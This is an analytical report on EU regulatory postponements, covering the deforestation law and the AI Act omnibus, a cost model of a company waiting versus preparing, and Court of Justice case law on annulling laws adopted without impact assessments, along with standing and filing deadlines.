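The Deforestation Regulation of 2023 bans the sale of products such as coffee, cocoa, palm oil and wood if they come from recently deforested land. Companies have to trace where the goods were produced and file a "due diligence statement" in an EU IT system.

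Large and medium-sized companies originally had to comply with the EU's deforestation regulation from 30 December 2024. At the end of that year the EU moved the date to 30 December 2025, and a year later to 30 December 2026, according to WiseTech Academy. Micro and small firms now have until 30 June 2027, though EY (2026) notes that this date does not apply to products already covered by the EU's older timber law.

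When the EU first delayed the deforestation law, Parliament tried to add a "no risk" category with lighter duties for products from some countries. The Council refused, and the final text changed only the dates.

The official reason for the second postponement was that the IT system needed improvement, according to the European Parliament's *Deforestation law*. The Commission had proposed only a grace period for large and medium-sized companies. Parliament and Council replaced this with a one-year delay for everyone, according to Linklaters. Parliament approved the use of its urgent procedure on 13 November 2025 and adopted its position on 26 November, Mondaq reported.

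This time Parliament and the Council also reduced companies' duties. Companies further down the supply chain must collect less information, and small and micro operators need to submit only a simple one-off declaration, according to ESG Today's *EU Parliament, Council Agree to Simplify, Delay Supply Chain Deforestation Law*. The EU also removed books, newspapers and other printed products from the law, citing their limited deforestation risk, according to Lewis Silkin (2025).

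Some of these changes fit the official reason, since fewer statements mean less work for an overloaded IT system. But the IT problem does not explain the change for books, because it has no bearing on the deforestation risk they pose. Parliament and Council also ordered the Commission to complete another simplification review by 30 April 2026, eight months before the new start date. A company that began preparing in January 2026 could not be sure that the duties would still be the same by the summer.

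Companies that prepared for the original date spent the money two years early, and some probably collected information the revised law no longer requires. Nestlé and Ferrero were among the large food companies that publicly opposed a second delay.

The 2026 review kept the December date. In announcing it, the Commission promised "legal stability and predictability", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes simplification review of EU Deforestation Regulation*. The certification company SCS Global Services told companies in 3BL Media's *EUDR 2026* that there would be no more delays and that compliance costs were down 75%. In July the Commission adopted measures on which products the law covers, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels adopts implementation measures for EU's Deforestation Regulation* (2026).

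At the end of October, the deforestation rules were still due to start on 30 December 2026 (Euronews, *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in*, 2026). Both earlier delays became law only weeks before the deadlines they postponed, so a sceptical company may have waited until late autumn to take the new date seriously.

### Does one postponement lead to another?

| Postponement | Main reason given | Duties reduced at the same time? |
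|---|---|---|
| Devices, 2020 | Pandemic | No |
| Devices, 2023 | Too few notified bodies and unprepared manufacturers | No |
| Deforestation, 2024 | Companies and trading partners not ready | No |
| Deforestation, 2025 | IT system not ready | Yes |

The EU needed a second delay for medical devices in 2023 because there were still too few notified bodies, not because it had granted the first. The extra year could not fix that shortage by itself. For the AI Act, this suggests watching whether the standards and notified bodies will be ready in time. If they are, the main official reason for a second delay disappears.

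Political opposition played a larger part in the deforestation case. The IT system was a real obstacle, but it also gave those who wanted a lighter law another chance to change the rules. Parliament failed to get lighter duties in 2024, but the institutions agreed on some a year later. Missing infrastructure can explain why legislators reopen a law, but not all the changes they then make.

Two laws are too few to show how often one postponement leads to another, and these two are well known partly because the EU postponed them repeatedly. A law that starts on time after one delay attracts less attention. The main device regulation is partly an example, because it started on its second date, in May 2021, and new devices have had to comply since then.

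The EU is also still postponing deadlines. On 26 November 2026, Parliament backed a two-year delay, to 2029, before importers of oil, gas and coal must monitor and report methane, according to News.at's *EU-Parlament gibt grünes Licht für Aufschub von Klimaregeln* (2026).

### Why a company might wait

Suppose a company can prepare for a new duty now, at cost C, or wait to see whether the deadline holds. If it waits and the deadline holds, it has to prepare in a hurry, which costs C plus a rush cost R. If the duty falls away, it pays nothing. If p is the probability that the deadline holds, the expected cost of waiting is p × (C + R). The company saves money by waiting if this is less than C, which means:

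p < C / (C + R)

With invented values of €30,000 for C and €20,000 for R, the company waits if p is below 30,000 / 50,000, or 0.6. Preparing costs €30,000. Waiting costs an average of €25,000 if the company thinks the deadline has a 50% chance of holding, and €40,000 if it thinks the chance is 80%.

This assumes the company cares only about average cost, can still comply if it starts late, and gains nothing from preparing for a duty that is later dropped. But early preparation can be useful even then, for example if a provider finds a bias in its hiring tool before a customer does. A company can also start with the cheaper steps, such as listing which of its systems might be high-risk.

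The most important assumption is that the EU removes the duty completely. If the EU only postpones it, the company still has to pay later. The next table uses the same costs but varies what happens if the EU does not keep the deadline. The last row assumes that paying later saves the company 5%.

| If the deadline does not hold | Cost to a company that waited | It waits if p is below |
|---|---|---|
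| The duty disappears | €0 | 0.60 |
| The duty becomes 75% cheaper | €7,500 | 0.53 |
| The duty starts later, unchanged | €28,500 | 0.07 |

A company that expects only another delay therefore has little reason to put off preparing, unless it is almost certain of the delay. It has much more reason if it expects the requirements to be cut. On this reasoning, the cuts in the sustainability package discouraged early preparation more than the medical device extensions did.

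Waiting can also make a delay more likely, because if many companies wait, their lack of preparation becomes an argument for postponement, as it did for medical devices in 2023. The device extension addressed this well by requiring manufacturers to apply to a notified body to get the extra time, so they could not benefit from it by doing nothing.

Some evidence suggests that uncertainty about policy makes companies hold back. *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016), by the economists Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis, uses newspaper articles to build an index of that uncertainty. When the index rose, American firms in sectors that depend heavily on government policy, such as defence and health care, tended to invest less and employ fewer people. This is a correlation, and it concerns investment in general, not compliance with a particular law.

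The evidence on medical devices is closer to the AI Act but less precise. *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, lists "regulatory uncertainty for companies" among the evaluation's findings. In its own summary, the Commission attributes unpredictability to implementation delays, administrative burdens and inconsistent application, so it is hard to say how much the delays contributed.

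It will be harder to tell whether AI companies are putting off compliance work. The Commission could count how many device manufacturers had applied to notified bodies, but most providers of Annex III systems will assess their own products. A year before the deadline, there will be no similar count of how many have started.

### The damage from keeping a deadline nobody can meet

Enforcing rules that companies can't follow also damages trust in the law. Keeping the May 2024 deadline for devices would have harmed the patients the law was meant to protect. Manufacturers would have had to stop selling thousands of products that doctors were using, mostly because nobody had been available to check them.

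The realistic alternative to postponement was probably for authorities to tolerate breaches. In December 2022, national authorities had already agreed on a common approach to devices whose old certificates expired before new ones were issued. The European Commission called this a temporary measure that could not cope with the number of certificates due to expire. Companies learn to ignore deadlines when authorities routinely tolerate breaches, just as they do when legislators keep moving the dates, but a formal postponement at least makes the rules clear.

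This argument is weaker for the AI Act because companies could comply without standards, and an employer that goes without a hiring tool for a few months is in less trouble than a hospital without the right implant. It is still a reason to give companies more time when the standards are late, but not to give the same time to those that have made no effort to comply.

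## Whether a court can annul a law passed without an impact assessment

The AI Act's new deadlines also depend on whether the AI omnibus is valid. The European Ombudsman can only criticise how the Commission prepared a bill, but the EU's Court of Justice can annul the resulting law. The Court does not require an impact assessment for every law, but it does expect Parliament and Council to show that they had enough information to judge whether a measure was proportionate, meaning suited to its aim and no more burdensome than necessary. The postponement would probably pass that test, but some of the rules Parliament and Council added during the negotiations are less likely to.

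### Firearms: other evidence can replace an assessment

In November 2015 the Commission responded to terrorist attacks by proposing stricter gun rules without an impact assessment. Parliament and Council adopted them in 2017, banning most private owners from having certain semi-automatic weapons. The Czech Republic asked the Court to annul the law because legislators had not studied how it would affect law-abiding gun owners. Hungary added that the Commission had agreed in 2016 to assess, in principle, the impact of every initiative in its work programme. Critics of the AI omnibus could make the same argument.

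In *Czech Republic v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed the case and held that the 2016 agreement does not require an impact assessment in every circumstance. The Commission must "as a rule" prepare one for a bill with significant effects. But legislators can do without it if they are in "a particular situation requiring it to be dispensed with" and have enough other information to judge whether the law is proportionate.

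Lawmakers had plenty of evidence on guns. The Commission had evaluated the old rules and drew on nine studies on subjects such as homicide, trafficking and the weapons used in mass shootings. It had also held a public consultation, and member states had supplied their own assessments.

The judges considered the evidence without ever explaining what the "particular situation" was. This helps the defenders of the AI omnibus. The Commission called that bill technical, which does not explain why an assessment was impossible, but the Court may not examine the reason closely if the evidence is good.

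### Cotton: a calculation that left out labour

In 2004 the Council changed the subsidies for cotton farmers. They would receive 65% of the old aid whatever they grew, and the other 35% only if they grew cotton. The Council wanted cotton to stay profitable enough for farmers to keep growing it. The Commission had not studied the reform's social and economic effects, although it had done so for tobacco. The Council relied on a Commission calculation of what a farmer would earn per hectare:

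| | Per hectare |
|---|---|
| Sale of raw cotton | €750 |
| Aid for growing cotton | €1,039 |
| Production costs | −€1,045 |
| **Margin** | **€744** |

This put cotton between durum wheat, at €334, and maize, at €914. But the cost calculation left out fixed labour, such as the work of farmers and their families. Spain produced studies that put the full cost at €1,862 or more, which would turn the margin into a loss of at least €73. The Commission replied that the labour figures varied too much between regions to be reliable and were hard to divide among a farm's crops.

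In September 2006 the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the scheme without deciding whose figures were right. It found that the Council should have considered labour costs, which were plainly relevant even if the data were hard to obtain. The Council had also failed to examine whether the plants that process raw cotton would survive, although farmers can't sell their crop without a plant nearby. The judges kept the scheme in force until the EU replaced it, because farmers might already have adapted to it.

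### Lorries: a rule nobody had studied

The Mobility Package of 2020 changed the rules for road haulage. Parliament and Council added a requirement, which the Commission had not proposed, that lorries used for international transport return to a base in the haulier's home country every eight weeks. The aim was to ensure that hauliers really operated from the country where they were established. Seven governments, including those of Lithuania, Poland and Romania, sued.

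In *Lithuania v Parliament and Council* (2024), the Court of Justice went through the evidence that the two institutions said they had used:

- The package's impact assessment described the haulage market and examined other ways to reach the same goal, but not this one.
- The IRU, a road transport association, had estimated that returns every three or four weeks would add 80 to 135 million kilometres a year. It gave the figure in an open letter without explaining the calculation.
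- A study for Polish hauliers offered only a preliminary and rough estimate.
- The governments had supplied information of their own, but Parliament and Council could not show how they had used it.

The Court annulled the duty to return vehicles without deciding whether it was disproportionate. The Commission had published a study of the duty's effects in February 2021, but legislators needed that information before they voted. In January 2025 the Commission said it had no plans to bring the duty back, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not reverse annulment of provision on return of vehicles*.

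The Court also upheld a late addition by Parliament and Council that required a four-day pause before a foreign lorry could resume domestic deliveries in the same country. In its impact assessment, the Commission had considered and rejected such a pause and had analysed similar limits. Legislators therefore knew what they were choosing and were free to disagree with the Commission.

ClientEarth's *Potential Legal Challenges Under EU Law to the Proposed Omnibus Directive* (2025), a legal analysis of Omnibus I that the environmental group commissioned, attributes the lorry ruling to "the absence of an impact assessment". This is slightly overstated, since the Court would have accepted other evidence. The ruling still constrains elected politicians, who must be able to show what they knew about the likely effects of a law. It does not require a full assessment of every amendment, because the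 Commission's research would then limit what they could change.

### How the AI omnibus would fare

A postponement is easier to defend than a new burden. In these cases the Court asks, among other things, whether the aim of a law justifies its cost to companies. The Mobility Package also required hauliers to let drivers return home regularly, and the final version was more flexible than the Commission's proposal. The Court of Justice of the European Union saw no need for a further assessment, because the change made the duty less costly. (The English text calls an assessment "all the more necessary", which contradicts the reasoning around it and is presumably a slip.)

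The new AI Act dates also reduce companies' costs. Parliament and the Council could cite the staff working document, the call for evidence and the data protection bodies' opinion. The two institutions chose the latest dates the Commission had proposed, so Commission staff had at least considered a delay of that length.

The delay is most open to challenge over the missing estimate of harm to job applicants, patients and others. The cotton ruling suggests that poor data does not excuse legislators from considering a relevant factor. But the labour costs in that case determined whether the scheme could achieve its own aim. Harm to applicants affects whether the delay is justified, not whether it gives companies time to prepare. On whether a delay is justified, the Court gives legislators wide discretion and steps in only if the measure is "manifestly inappropriate", which would be hard to show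 when the delay is to wait for late standards.

The provisions that Parliament and Council added themselves, such as the transfer of machinery and the ban on sexual deepfakes, look more like the lorry rule. The two institutions may have had evidence, but they would have to produce it and show how they used it. For machinery, they could cite the AI Act's 2021 impact assessment. That would be of limited help, because the Court did not let them use an assessment of one measure to justify a different one. The transfer does remove duties from manufacturers, which counts in the institutions' favour.

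The deepfake ban creates a new duty, so it seems the closest match to the lorry case. There was ample public evidence of the harm. But the judges in that case distinguished between evidence of a problem and evidence about the effects of the solution, and nobody seems to have assessed what the ban would cost small developers. A court would probably still be reluctant to strike down the ban, though it may be more open to challenge than the delay.

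Even a successful challenge to one of these additions would leave the new dates in place. The Court annulled only the lorry rule and left the rest of the regulation in force.

### Consultation, fundamental rights and broken expectations

Article 11 of the Treaty on European Union requires the Commission to consult the parties concerned. Lithuania relied on it in the lorry case, but the Court decided that point on proportionality grounds without discussing the article. A protocol to the Treaties also requires the Commission to "consult widely" before it proposes a law, unless the matter is exceptionally urgent.

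This argument applies better to Omnibus I, which had an invitation-only meeting, than to the AI omnibus, which had an open call for evidence. People could not comment on a draft of the AI omnibus, but the protocol does not explicitly require that they see one.

ClientEarth also cites a case in which the company behind the Nord Stream 2 pipeline challenged a gas law before the General Court, the EU's lower court. In ClientEarth's reading, the judges suggested that poor consultation or a missing assessment could be a procedural error serious enough to invalidate a law. They found no such error in that case and dismissed the action, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline* (2024) reports. The company has appealed.

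The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires any limit on a right to be necessary and proportionate. In 2014 the Court used the Charter to annul a directive that made telecoms companies store data about their customers' communications. ClientEarth argues that withdrawing a protection can also limit a right, if the EU is barred from weakening existing protections. More than 100 lawyers and academics, worried about Omnibus I, asked Parliament's legal affairs committee to seek an opinion from Parliament's lawyers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 100 lawyers and academics warn that omnibus proposal could expose Commission*.

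The Charter argument is harder to make against the AI Act's delay. The telecoms directive intruded on people's privacy, while the delay leaves them with the protection they already had. The ruling that ClientEarth cites against weakening existing protections concerned how Malta appoints judges, which is very different from product rules that had not yet started to apply. The wider permission to use sensitive data for correcting bias is more open to a Charter challenge because it directly affects people's privacy, but the safeguards that Parliament and Council attached make it easier to defend.

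But Eleanor Sharpston, the advocate general who advised the judges in the firearms case, concluded that the 2016 agreement creates no general duty to carry out assessments. Under the agreement, assessments are "not a substitute for political decisions".

Companies that prepared for August 2026 might argue that the EU breached their legitimate expectations. To succeed, they would need to have received precise and unconditional assurances from an EU institution. Spain lost this argument in the cotton case because politicians had discussed the wider farm reform since 1992, and a "prudent and circumspect" business could have foreseen it. The governments in the lorry case also lost this argument, even over a duty to install new tachographs (devices that record driving times) at least nine years earlier than planned (Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court broadly confirms the validity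 of the Mobility Package* (2024)).

The companies' best evidence would be the Commission's statement in July 2025 that it would not pause the Act. But the Commission cannot promise what Parliament and the Council will do, and its proposal for a delay was public from November 2025.

### Who can sue, and by when

National governments, Parliament, the Council and the Commission can ask the Court to annul an EU law without showing that it affects them. A company, a campaign group or a private person must show that the law concerns them directly and individually, which rules out almost all their challenges to general laws. ClientEarth notes that Nicholas Emiliou, an advocate general at the Court, has called for the judges to re-examine this restriction.

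Environmental groups can also ask the Commission to review some of its decisions, and sue if it refuses. In September 2026 the General Court held that they could not use this procedure to challenge the EU's climate targets or the impact assessment behind them (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). Verfassungsblog's *Who Can Demand Justification for the EU’s Climate Ambition?* (2026) warns that the ruling could close one of the few routes open to civil society. The procedure covers only environmental law, so it would not have helped critics of the AI omnibus.

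Everyone else has to go through a national court, which can ask the Court of Justice whether an EU law is valid. This route stays open after the deadline for direct actions, but it is easier for people on whom the law imposes a duty. A company fined under the deepfake ban could argue that the ban is invalid. A rejected job applicant would have to sue over duties that the omnibus has postponed, and then convince the judge that the postponement might be invalid.

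The time limit for a direct action is two months. The period starts 14 days after publication in the Official Journal, and the Court's rules add ten days for distance. For the AI omnibus, this gives:

- publication on 24 July 2026, plus 14 days: 7 August;
- plus two months: 7 October;
- plus ten days: 17 October, a Saturday, which moves the deadline to Monday 19 October 2026.

The Mobility Package was published on 31 July 2020, so by the same calculation the deadline for seeking its annulment was 26 October, the day the last of the governments sued. For the Omnibus I directive that cut sustainability duties, the deadline was 22 May 2026.

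No direct action against Omnibus I seems to have become public. It is too early to tell for the AI omnibus, because notices of new cases appear in the Official Journal with a delay. For example, Nord Stream 2 lodged its appeal on 5 February 2025, and the notice, *Case C-118/25 P* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), appeared on 31 March. With the same delay, the notice of a case lodged on 19 October 2026 would appear around 12 December.

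A ruling would come too late to restore the original start dates. The firearms case took two years and four months, and the lorry case almost four years. Even at the faster pace, a case filed in October 2026 would end in February 2029, after both sets of high-risk duties had begun. A ruling could still affect the legacy clause. Without the omnibus, the cut-off would return to August 2026, and hiring tools first sold during the delay would lose their exemption. But the judges might well protect companies that had relied on the later date, as they protected the cotton farmers.
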